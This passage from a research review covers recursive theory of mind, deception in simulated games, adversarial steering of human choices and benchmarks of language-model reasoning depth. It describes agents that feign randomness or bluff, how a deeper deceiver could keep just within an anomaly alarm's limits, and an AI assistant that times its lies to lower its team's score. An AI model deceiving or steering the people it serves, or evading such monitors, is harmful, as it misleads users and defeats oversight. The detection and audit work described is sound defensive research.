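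The first sum covers every earlier state s, every earlier type θ_j with the same fixed features as θ_j′, and every action a_j that j may have taken. P(a_j | θ_j) is the probability that this type would take that action. T is the probability that the two agents' joint action a turns state s into s′, and O_i is the probability that i would then observe o_i. The second sum covers every observation o_j that j may have made, each with probability O_j. The term τ is 1 if that observation would change j's belief from b_j to b_j′, and 0 otherwise. The factor β rescales the results so that they add up to one.

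For example, suppose agents i and j both start at 50% and listen, and i hears a growl from the left. Agent i doesn't know what j heard, but it knows that j's hearing is as good as its own.

| Tiger's side | Growl that j heard | Agent i's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 72% |
| Left | Right | 13% |
| Right | Left | 2% |
| Right | Right | 13% |

So agent i is about 75% sure that j also thinks the tiger is on the left. If both listen again, i can estimate how likely it is that j has heard two growls from the same side and is about to open a door.

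The framework assumes that no agent can directly alter another's mind. Agent i can change j's beliefs only through what j observes, so to deceive j, i has to produce evidence that j will misread.

### Why depth k cannot represent depth k + 1

An agent at level l has beliefs only about partners up to level l−1. Updating only shifts probability among these partners, so no amount of evidence can make the agent believe that its partner is at level l or higher.

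Adding the deeper partner to the list makes the agent's model circular. The agent would need a model of the partner's model of the agent, including the agent's current beliefs. Those beliefs would now include the new partner, whose model includes the agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, two limits on what formal systems can prove and computer programs can decide.

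An agent can move up a level, but a partner could always be deeper still. Each added level also takes more computation. With M candidate models per level, an agent at level l has to solve roughly M^l planning problems, which is about a thousand for ten candidates and three levels.

A shallow agent can't represent a deeper partner's reasoning, but it may still be able to predict the partner's behavior. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow an agent to model its partner without attributing beliefs to it, for example by counting the partner's past moves. If such a model matches the deeper partner's behavior, the shallow agent can respond well without understanding the reasoning behind it. The deceptions in Alon and colleagues' games succeed partly because the shallower agents consider only a few types of partner.

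### A buyer that hides its preferences

Alon and colleagues use the depth-of-mentalizing scale, which starts at −1 (no partner model). Each deeper agent assumes its partner is exactly one step below it, though some also allow for a partner that acts at random. Adding one to these numbers gives the level-k scale.

The simplest game comes from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). A buyer chooses between an apple and an orange at different distances and loses a point for each step it walks. A seller sees the choice and sets prices for a second sale. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

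Suppose the orange is worth 10 to the buyer and is 9 steps away, while the apple is worth nothing and is 1 step away. A depth −1 buyer ignores the seller and gets the orange. The depth 0 seller infers that the buyer values oranges at 9 or more, and charges about 9 for the next one. A depth 1 buyer foresees this and takes the apple. The seller then concludes only that the apple is probably worth more than 1 to the buyer, and does best to charge about 5 for either fruit.

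| | Buyer gets the orange first | Buyer takes the apple first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of first fruit minus walk | 1 | −1 |
| Later price of the orange | 9 | 5 |
| Value of second fruit minus price | 1 | 5 |
| Buyer's total | 2 | 4 |
| Seller's income | 9 | 5 |

The buyer gives up 2 points at first and saves 4 later, at the seller's expense. These figures ignore the random errors the simulated buyers sometimes make.

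A depth 2 seller expects this trick. It knows that a depth 1 buyer takes a fruit this close whatever it prefers, so it ignores the choice and prices both fruits equally. In this example the orange still costs 5. The seller no longer draws a false conclusion, but it can't tell which fruit the buyer wants. A depth 3 buyer has little room for further tricks and behaves much like a depth 1 buyer. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of depth level off, at least in games like this one. They also stress that theory of mind produces deception only when the two agents' interests conflict.

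### A sender that pretends to be random

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies a longer deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything that round.

The depth 0 receiver considers three types of sender, all at depth −1. One makes random offers. The other two are bargainers that start near zero and raise their offer after a rejection. One bargainer tries to keep at least 0.1 of the unit and the other at least 0.5. Rejecting low offers makes sense against a bargainer because the next offer will be higher. A random sender doesn't respond to rejection, so the receiver does best to accept whatever it offers.

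A depth 1 sender takes advantage of this by posing as random. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a bargainer would hardly ever make. A random sender has 11 possible offers, so it would open with 0.3 once in 11 games. If each bargainer would do so once in a thousand games, a receiver that began with equal odds would become 98% sure that the sender is random. The sender then drops to a very low offer and repeats it, and the receiver keeps accepting.

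The low offers don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence. Yet a random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.1 or less in fewer than one in a hundred million games. The receiver misses this because it only compares the three types with one another and never checks whether the best of them fits the offers well.

If the sender offers 0.3 once and then 0.1 eleven times, the receiver gets 1.4 units over the game and the sender gets 10.6. A truly random sender would have given the receiver 6 on average. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) measured the advantage in simulations of the same game in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. A deceptive sender that wanted at least 0.1 for itself kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one that wanted at least 0.5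 kept 70% more.

A depth 2 receiver recognizes the trick and responds with its own. Even if it would accept very little, it rejects low offers the way a more demanding receiver would, which leads the tougher of the two deceptive senders to offer more. This narrows the sender's lead but doesn't eliminate it.

### A bluff in a zero-sum game

The second game in the paper by Alon, Barnby and colleagues is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two sets of payoffs, chosen at random, applies to all 12 rounds. The row player can know which set applies, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. Each payoff is the amount that goes from the column player to the row player.

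| Payoffs and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Set 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Set 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Set 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. It therefore plays top under set 1, where the average payoff is 2 for top and 0.67 for bottom, and it plays bottom under set 2. A depth 0 column player that sees top infers set 1 and chooses middle, where it loses nothing.

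A depth 1 row player under set 1 opens with bottom instead. The column player infers set 2 and chooses left, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4 points. (The paper's text swaps the left and middle columns here, so this description follows the paper's payoffs.) The two players' rewards differed by an average of 7 points, out of a possible 8 in a single round.

A depth 2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, so the row player loses 2. The depth 1 row player now can't understand its partner, because it has no model of a column player that recognizes the bluff. It attributes the unexpected choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

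### The cost of modeling a simple partner too deeply

Suppose a man waves to a friend, who doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen him, or may have seen him and ignored him. The man could even suspect that his friend followed him there just to upset him by not waving. Alon, Schulz and colleagues use an example like this to explain "overmentalizing", which means attributing more complex intentions to people than they have.

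The depth 2 receiver makes this mistake because it assumes that every sender is either random or a depth 1 deceiver. It needs an average of five rounds to recognize a truly random sender, compared with two for a depth 0 receiver, because a deceiver would also try to look random.

The receiver loses more against the simple bargainers. They open near zero, while a deceiver would open higher, so the receiver wrongly concludes that they are random and accepts most of their offers. A bargainer only raises its offer after a rejection, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake. In an earlier set of simulations with different settings, the depth 2 receiver also lost money by being too suspicious of a random sender.

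Whether the receiver suspects deception also depends on how deliberate it thinks other agents' choices are. When the researchers made the non-random agents choose much more erratically, the depth 2 receiver mistook random offers for the errors of a harmless depth 1 sender.

A more flexible partner model might prevent these mistakes. Alon and colleagues suggest letting the agent consider every lower depth, as in the cognitive hierarchy, though this would take more computing. The k-ToM agents in the hide-and-seek experiments already do this. The losses thus come from poor calibration, since the depth 2 receiver can't consider that its partner might be a simple bargainer.

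Excess depth can also hurt agents trying to cooperate. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), pairs of language-model agents had to coordinate their choices. After a failure, two agents with first-order theory of mind each expected the other to switch, so neither did and they failed again.

Alon and colleagues propose that overmentalizing may help explain paranoia, but the evidence from people is mixed. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, participants with higher paranoia scores were more likely to suspect that another player meant to harm them, even when that player had no rational reason to. The study attributes this to a lower threshold for detecting threats, which doesn't require deeper reasoning. The review *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?* reports that the few studies on the question found no association between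 mentalizing and paranoia. But those studies were too small to rule one out, and their participants were in the early stages of psychosis.

### An alarm for behavior that fits no known type

A depth 0 receiver can't work out why a sender would pretend to be random, but it could still notice that eleven tiny offers in a row are strange. Alon, Barnby and colleagues built a defense on this idea and called it ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph (*ℵ-IPOMDP*, journal version, 2026).

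The agent runs two tests on each type of partner it knows. The first checks whether the partner's behavior is typical of that type. If the type's moves don't depend on earlier moves, the agent compares how often the partner makes each move a with how often that type should make it:

|F_observed(a) − F_expected(a)| ≤ δ · F_expected(a)

The parameter δ sets how large a difference the agent tolerates. If moves do depend on earlier ones, the agent simulates many games with that type and compresses each sequence of moves with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The partner fails the test if its sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones.

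The second test checks whether the agent's total winnings fall between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of what it would win in simulated games with that type.

If a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the agent stops relying on its partner model and switches to a defensive strategy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, which costs both sides money. The threat is credible because the program carries it out automatically. A deeper sender can foresee this and has a reason to avoid triggering the switch.

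In the simulations, the deceptive senders still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and make enough generous ones to keep the receiver's winnings in the expected range. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%, comparable to a drop from 5:1 to 3:1.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earned more. Depending on the settings, its average reward against a deceptive sender ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round, and some settings cut its reward by more than half compared with having no defense. The sender set to keep at least 0.5 took part only when the alarm was lenient. Strict alarms also went off against truly random senders, so the receiver turned down money.

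The 40% result comes from a setting of ω = 0.3, which looks strict. As the published algorithm is written, the receiver's winnings had to fall in the middle 40% of the simulated totals, a test that a truly random sender would fail more often than not.

In the zero-sum game, the researchers gave the defense to a bluffing depth 1 row player and matched it with a depth 2 column player. The row player detected that its opponent's choices didn't fit a depth 0 player, so it stopped bluffing and switched to the row with the best worst case. Under set 1 that row is top, which never loses money. The column player's best response was then middle, and both players received nothing.

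A deeper agent that knows how the alarm works can keep its deception just within the limits. The alarm may also go off when there is no deception, because the agent's model of a harmless partner is wrong or the partner is simpler than expected. Alon and colleagues warn that a deceiver could also behave well until the last moment, when it is too late to retaliate. They suggest that a similar alarm could monitor a language model's output for attempts to manipulate users, but they haven't tested this. The threat in the ultimatum game works because the sender needs the receiver's agreement in every round, but a system that talks to millions of people may lose little when one of them stops talking to it.

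### How far the limit applies to people

People don't have a fixed list of partner types or a fixed depth of reasoning. In the competitive games described earlier, many reasoned more deeply when their opponent did. People also know that others may lie, whereas the depth 0 receiver has no concept of a sender that wants to mislead it. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, children start to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three.

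People can also be suspicious without knowing why. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) offers a formal theory of how this might happen. In its model, a person tries several explanations of another's behavior. If none fits well enough, she rejects them all, but the failed attempt still affects how she reasons later. A customer who can't make sense of a salesman's offer might therefore become wary of him without working out the trick. The theory also separates how deeply a person can reason from how sophisticated she thinks the other person is, so she can believe that someone is outsmarting her in a way she can't follow.

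The formal limit is therefore too strict to describe people, who can suspect a deeper agent without understanding it. However, they may not suspect it in time. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth.

The simulated deceivers know their partner's starting beliefs, how it updates them and how randomly it chooses. A real agent would have to estimate all of this for each person, so the 40–70% advantage in the ultimatum game may not carry over to people.

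Alon, Schulz and colleagues propose an experiment in which people play the ultimatum game against computer senders of different depths, for at least 12 rounds each. They expect most people to adapt to the sender's depth. They expect people prone to paranoia to reason too deeply about simple senders, but to do as well as anyone else against a sender that is trying to deceive them.

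## Steering people's choices with a learned model and no recursion

In the simulated games, researchers gave the deceivers an exact account of how their partners form beliefs. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained an agent that started without such an account and learned from records of people's choices. Its task was to steer people toward preset choices or outcomes. Nobody programmed nested beliefs into it, so its results help show whether influence requires them.

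### A predictor and an adversary

The method has two stages. In the first, a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, learns to predict people's choices. It receives a person's last choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The training data come from people nobody was trying to steer.

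In the second stage, another program, the adversary, is trained by interacting with this network, because training it on people would take far too long. The adversary controls, for example, which choices are rewarded, and it scores points when the network behaves as intended. The training uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for the strategy that scores the most points over the whole task.

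New participants then do the task with the trained adversary in control. In two of the three tasks, the network summarizes each person's choices as they make them, and the adversary uses that summary to decide what to do next.

### Three tasks

| Task | People in training data | People tested | Limit on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 484 | 157 | exactly 25 rewards for each option | people chose the target 70% of the time |
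| Response inhibition | 770 | 139 | exactly 10% "no-go" trials | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, adversary maximizes its earnings | 232 | 209 | five possible repayments | it earned more than a random partner |
| Trust game, adversary equalizes earnings | 232 | 155 | five possible repayments | smaller earnings gap than with a random partner |

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Both squares had to pay equally often overall, so the adversary could not reward the target square every time.

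The adversary got around this limit by controlling what people discovered. It first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once a person had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where she was unlikely to find them. A person who chose that square 10% of the time at those moments would find, on average, 2.5 of its 25 rewards. The adversary also saved some of the target's rewards and used them to bring people back when they strayed. Some simulated players went straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

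This is influence because it changes what people do. It exploits their inability to learn about rewards they never see, even though none of the feedback was false.

In the response-inhibition task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the 350 symbols. It had no data on how the individual was responding, so it relied on how people make mistakes on average. It spread the rare symbols over the task but put more of them near the end, when people make more mistakes. Errors rose by 23%, but Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so this figure applies only to the more careful participants.

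In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary, as trustee, returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The version of the adversary that maximized its own earnings began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments.

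The version that equalized earnings also built trust early. It could equalize them only if the person invested at least 5 units, because a person who invests 4 keeps 16, while the trustee receives only 12. If the person invests 10 and the trustee returns a third, both players end up with 20.

The random trustee is a weak comparison for the first version. It returned half on average, so another trustee could earn more than it did just by returning less, even if people invested the same amounts. A trustee that followed a simple rule, such as repaying generously for two rounds and then repaying little, would have been a better baseline for measuring how much the learned strategy added.

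### How much the predictor contributed

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-option task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a competition to steer people's choices. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards in advance, far too many to test on people. They showed in simulations how much a good model of the chooser helps. The simulated chooser used Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of each option's reward and tending to pick the option with the higher estimate.

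| Basis of the reward schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted to past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | not tested |
| Correct model of the chooser | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the chooser | 53% | 52% |

With the wrong model, steering worked no better than the simple rule, even when the schedule adapted to each choice. Dezfouli and colleagues also found that steering depended on the model, with each adversary calibrated to one kind of partner. Their adversary for people led the network that imitates people to make the target choice 76.4% of the time, but a Q-learner only 55.2% of the time. The adversary trained on Q-learners reached 73.4% against a Q-learner and 58.1% against the imitation of people.

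However, a hand-written rule did as well with people as the learned predictor. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered the competition with an algorithm based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. Trying the other option interrupted the pattern. The algorithm placed rewards on the other option only when the target was also rewarded or near the end.

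This rule led 262 people to choose the target option 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% for the PNAS adversary. The two groups of participants were separate, so the match is only approximate. People steered by the rule earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who kept choosing both options about equally often earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6.

The competition's organizers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that schedules based on quantitative models worked best. That seems to conflict with the hand-written rule beating every other entry. The organizers were probably comparing schedules fixed in advance, the subject of their earlier preprint, while the rule adapted to people's choices. The 70% result is not evidence that steering people in this task takes machine learning, let alone nested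 beliefs. The rule's designers had their own partner model, a few assumptions about what people find rewarding.

### Whether the predictor contains hidden recursion

The adversary's partner model is one nested step deep because it predicts what the person will do. Unlike the k-ToM agents in hide-and-seek, the adversary learned from data how people respond, and it plans over the whole task.

In the trust game this count may be too low. An investor who receives a generous repayment may ask whether the trustee is fair or is baiting her. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, modeled that question explicitly for the same game. Each player has a "guilt" parameter α, unknown to the other, and values an outcome as

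own payoff − α · max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

Suppose the investor hands over all 20 units, so the trustee holds 60. A trustee with α = 1 values keeping everything at 60 − 60 = 0 and an even split at 30, so it shares. A trustee with α = 0.4 values keeping everything at 60 − 24 = 36, so it shares only if sharing brings larger investments later.

Hula and colleagues number levels of depth the same way Alon and colleagues do. A level-0 investor tries to infer the trustee's guilt, and a level-1 trustee takes that inference into account. In simulations, level-1 trustees with α = 0.4 returned more than a fair share at first and became greedy later, much as the PNAS adversary did. Level-0 investors believed these trustees were fair until almost the end. Level-2 investors stayed cautious and cut their investments soon after repayments fell.

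In this game, planning further ahead can outweigh a deeper partner model. For almost the entire game, a level-1 trustee that planned seven steps ahead exploited a level-2 investor that planned only two. A trustee that planned two steps ahead turned greedy too early and built less trust.

Nested beliefs and a learned predictor can thus lead to the same strategy, and an observer who saw only the repayments could not tell which had produced it. There is some evidence that real investors reason about the trustee. In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, a model with nested beliefs gave the choices of 195 investors an average probability of about 30% per round, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. A simple reinforcement-learning model did no better than guessing. (The nested model's fit depended on treating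 level-0 investors as unable to learn, but Hula and colleagues later got a similar fit without that assumption.)

A network trained on such people can reproduce the results of their reasoning without doing the reasoning itself. It only needs to learn that investments rise after generous repayments. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, the trust-game network had three internal units, so three numbers summarized everything that had happened in the game so far. One of them might track something like the investor's opinion of the trustee, which would be a compressed trace of her reasoning.

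An experiment could test how much of that reasoning the network has captured. The network's inputs are moves and money, so its predictions stay the same whatever the investor believes about her partner. Researchers could tell some investors that the trustee is a program built to maximize its earnings, while giving them the same repayments as everyone else. If their investments changed, the network's predictions would not reflect the change. The framing effect in the hide-and-seek experiments suggests that their investments would change.

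### An assistant that lies to its team

A later paper, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), compared two partner models in the same attack. Twenty-five teams of three students each answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and points given to a correct answer counted toward the team's score. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. In the remaining 15, it chose when to lie so as to lower the score. When it lied, it supported a wrong answer given by the member who had been most accurate so far.

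To time its lies, the assistant had to predict how they would affect the team's trust in it. One version used a cognitive model from earlier research, in which average trust after n_s correct and n_f wrong answers is

(1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f)

The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, trust is 75% after eight correct answers and two wrong ones, and another wrong answer lowers it to 69%. The other version used a small neural network that predicted the points directly from recent results.

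The neural network predicted people's points more accurately than the cognitive model, and the attack based on it lowered scores more (p < 0.05 for the difference between the attacks). Scores fell significantly under the neural network attack (p < 0.01) but not under the cognitive model attack (p = 0.12). The neural network attack was more effective even though the network only fitted behavior, while the cognitive model represents a belief about the assistant and is arguably the deeper description.

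The comparison is confounded because the two attackers also had different objectives and planning horizons. With 12 teams in one group and 13 in the other, chance differences between teams also matter. No group had an assistant that lied at random, so some of the damage may come simply from the assistant being less accurate.

Teams became suspicious and, under the stronger attack, gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. Teams also failed to learn which of their human members to trust.

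### Auditing reward schedules

Both options in the two-option task had exactly 25 rewards, so counting rewards would not reveal the steering, which lies in their timing. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose detecting the steering from people's behavior. They fit a recurrent network with only four internal units to a person's choices and look for the network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network settles if the same event keeps happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing.

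Under an adversary, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these values are read as log-odds, the chance of choosing the option rose from 44% to 75%. People who would normally drift away from an unrewarded option now tended to stay with it. The proposed audit estimates this point for each user from behavioral logs and flags anyone whose point has moved outside the normal range.

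The normal range has to be measured on users whom nobody is steering, and such users may be hard to find on a platform that always controls the rewards. Preferences can also drift for innocent reasons, such as an option improving. An auditor who flagged everyone outside the middle 99% of the normal range would flag 10,000 of a service's million users even if nobody were steering them. A shift across the whole user base would be better evidence of steering than individual flags.

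Auditors with access to the platform's records could check whether rewards for one option tend to appear when the user is unlikely to choose it, and compare this with a schedule that ignores her behavior. This test would detect both the PNAS adversary and the hand-written rule, but it requires records of rewards that nobody claimed.

George and colleagues report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be to it (r = −0.60). The 36% who resisted were nearly indifferent between the options at the start. A platform could use this measurement from the audit to protect susceptible users or to target them.

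### When people notice the steering

A learned predictor is reliable only in situations like those in its training data, and an adversary tends to push people into unfamiliar ones. The trust-game network was trained on investors whose trustee repaid at random, so it had few examples of how people react to a partner that wins their trust and then exploits it. In the two-option task, the adversary did somewhat worse with real people, with target choices falling from 76.4% against the network to 70%, though Dezfouli and colleagues note that the people tested may also have differed from those in the training data.

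The predictor's largest errors should come when people realize that someone is steering them. A person who suspects that rewards depend on her habits might start choosing at random, or try the neglected option at unusual times. In the two-option task, this would earn her more rewards, since the hidden ones are still available. A predictor trained on unsuspecting people would keep predicting choices that fit her old habits.

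Dezfouli and colleagues suggest correcting that failure by retraining the predictor on new data whenever people don't respond as intended, and they expect repeated rounds of this to work in many cases. With each retraining, the predictor would learn to predict people's countermeasures too. A platform with millions of users could collect such data quickly, but an agent negotiating once with a wary stranger could not.

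A deeper partner model would be most useful in that single encounter. An agent that models the other person's suspicion could anticipate her reaction to a generous first offer before it had any record of such reactions. None of these experiments tested that advantage, because their participants had no warning that the program was trying to steer them.

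## Tests of how many steps language models reason

An agent that has never dealt with a person can still try to predict her reactions by reasoning about what she expects. Researchers measure how many steps of this reasoning language models can do, but a model can also score high because of memory, a simple numerical pattern or a badly built question.

### Moves and explanations

One method is to infer a model's level from its moves in a game, but this fails when agents at different levels make the same move. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates the flaw with a simplified version. Suppose there are three peppers and two cherries, and a level-0 agent asks for two peppers and one cherry.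 A level-1 agent does best by asking for the rest, one pepper and one cherry. A level-2 agent then asks for two peppers and one cherry, the same as the level-0 agent.

A model can also give a memorized answer that looks like the result of many steps of reasoning. Economists have written about the beauty contest game for decades, so its standard answers are very likely in the training data.

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it moves, but the model may not act on that reasoning. In a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi had small models play a beauty contest in which the winning number was half the average guess. Each model predicted the average before making its own guess, and the smallest model often guessed higher than the average it had just predicted.

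The prompt also affects a model's measured depth. Zhang, Mao and colleagues asked a model to predict what the other players would do if they reasoned one level below it, then gave it those predictions when asking for its own move. Repeating this for several levels raised the same model's measured depth from 0.25 to 1.89 steps, close to the 1.91 estimated for readers of financial newspapers.

### Nested beliefs in stories

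In other tests, a model must judge what one character in a story thinks another character thinks. An early study, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), drew attention because GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall. The researchers used seven short stories and true-or-false statements of orders 2 to 6. They counted the reader's own belief as order 1, so order 6 means at most five further steps. At order 6, GPT-4 judged 92.9% of statements correctly, while the majority answer among human readers was correct for 82.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

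GPT-4 had scored only 73.2% at order 4, so it did better on questions that should have been harder. This is probably because the order of a question is a poor measure of the reasoning it requires. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cake and four people. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? If all four watched someone move the cake and saw each other watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. But if Amy and Ben see the cake go into a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to the fridge, a reader has to distinguish two events to say where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is.

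Their measure, "effective order", counts these events. A question about k people contains k shorter chains, starting with Amy alone, then Amy and Ben, and so on. For each chain j, let s_j be the latest event in the story that settles the belief in question. The effective order r is the number of different events:

r = |{s_1, …, s_k}| ≤ k

Of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, only 2.5% had an effective order of four. The order-6 statements in the test by Street and colleagues averaged 2.0, and no statement in it exceeded three. (A language model identified the events in those stories, so these counts may contain errors.)

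The researchers then built HopToM, a test with 1,000 main questions and 800 control questions that allow shortcuts. Each main question's effective order equals the number of beliefs it names. The table gives the percentage of main questions that models got right when they replied directly.

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
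| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Wrong answers would often have been correct for a shorter version of the question. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, made 75% of its fourth-order errors this way. In a small pilot where people couldn't reread the stories, they answered only about 9% of the main fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly.

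The models can exceed these low scores. When they could reason at length before answering, their average rose to 60.5% at order 4 and 57.9% at order 5. When the model only recorded who had seen what and a short program looked up the answer, the average reached 83.2% at order 4 and 85.8% at order 5. A test of the model alone can therefore underestimate what a product built around it can do.

### Four games that separate the levels

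Zhang and Sarkar's study, from August 2026, uses four games in which every level from 0 to 9 has its own best move.

| Game | Rules | Moves at levels 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and exactly 1 less earns 8. | 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12. Both players pay their bids, and a tie splits the prize. | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
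| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower bidder gets 80% of its demand and the other gets nothing. | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a circle each ask for 1 to 20. Asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbor earns 10, and exactly 7 more than the right neighbor earns 3. | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 |

In the first three games, a model could find the level-9 move by working out level 1 and repeating the same step. This shortcut fails in the ring game. At level 1, both neighbors ask for 20, and the best request is 17, which earns 27 with the bonus. The best requests at levels 2 and 3 are 14 and 11. But at level 4, when the neighbors ask for 11, subtracting three again gives 8, which earns only 18, while asking for 18 earns 21.

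Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B each played against opponents at levels 0 to 9, with 20 trials at each level of each game. The correct move was always one level above the opponent.

In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. For levels up to 3, it used ordinary language, such as "a basic strategic thinker" for a level-1 opponent. From level 4 on, it gave the level's number and explained how the levels build on each other.

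With this help, accuracy declined little as the required depth increased. Qwen and DeepSeek chose the correct move in 84–93% of trials, depending on the game. Gemma did nearly as well in three of the games, but tended to fail when the correct move was at level 9 or 10. Sonnet usually played one level too low once the correct level was above 4. It chose the exact level in only 41–54% of trials, but was within one level in 91–100%.

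Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but it took one too few. The errors began around the point where the prompt switched from words to numbers, so Sonnet may have miscounted the levels rather than reached a limit. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from that of depth.

In trials where both were clear, a model's move and what it expected its opponent to do almost always implied the same level of reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the expectation from the player's written explanation without seeing the player's move.

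Qwen and DeepSeek also got the ring game right in 86–87% of trials, which they could not have done by repeating a constant step. These models can follow a chain of best responses much further than the one to three steps typical of people, at least when the prompt tells them how many steps to take.

### Inferring depth from past moves

A real person comes without a description of her level. An agent has to infer it from what she has done, and some of her past choices will have been mistakes. The study's other condition is closer to this situation. The prompt contained no description of the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of its earlier moves. The researchers generated these moves with a rule that favors better ones:

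P(s) ∝ e^(λ·u(s))

Here u(s) is the payoff of move s against a player one level below the opponent, rescaled so that the worst move scores 0 and the best scores 1. λ sets how reliably the opponent picks good moves. A level-0 opponent moved at random. The table compares the average accuracy of the four models in both conditions, using the most reliable opponents (λ = 10).

| Game | Opponent described | Past moves only | Past moves only, within one level |
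|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| All-pay auction | 81% | 14% | 83% |
| Nash demand | 77% | 2% | 3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Across the four games, average accuracy fell from 77% to 41%. Accuracy fell further with less reliable opponents, and the models' stated expectations no longer matched their moves.

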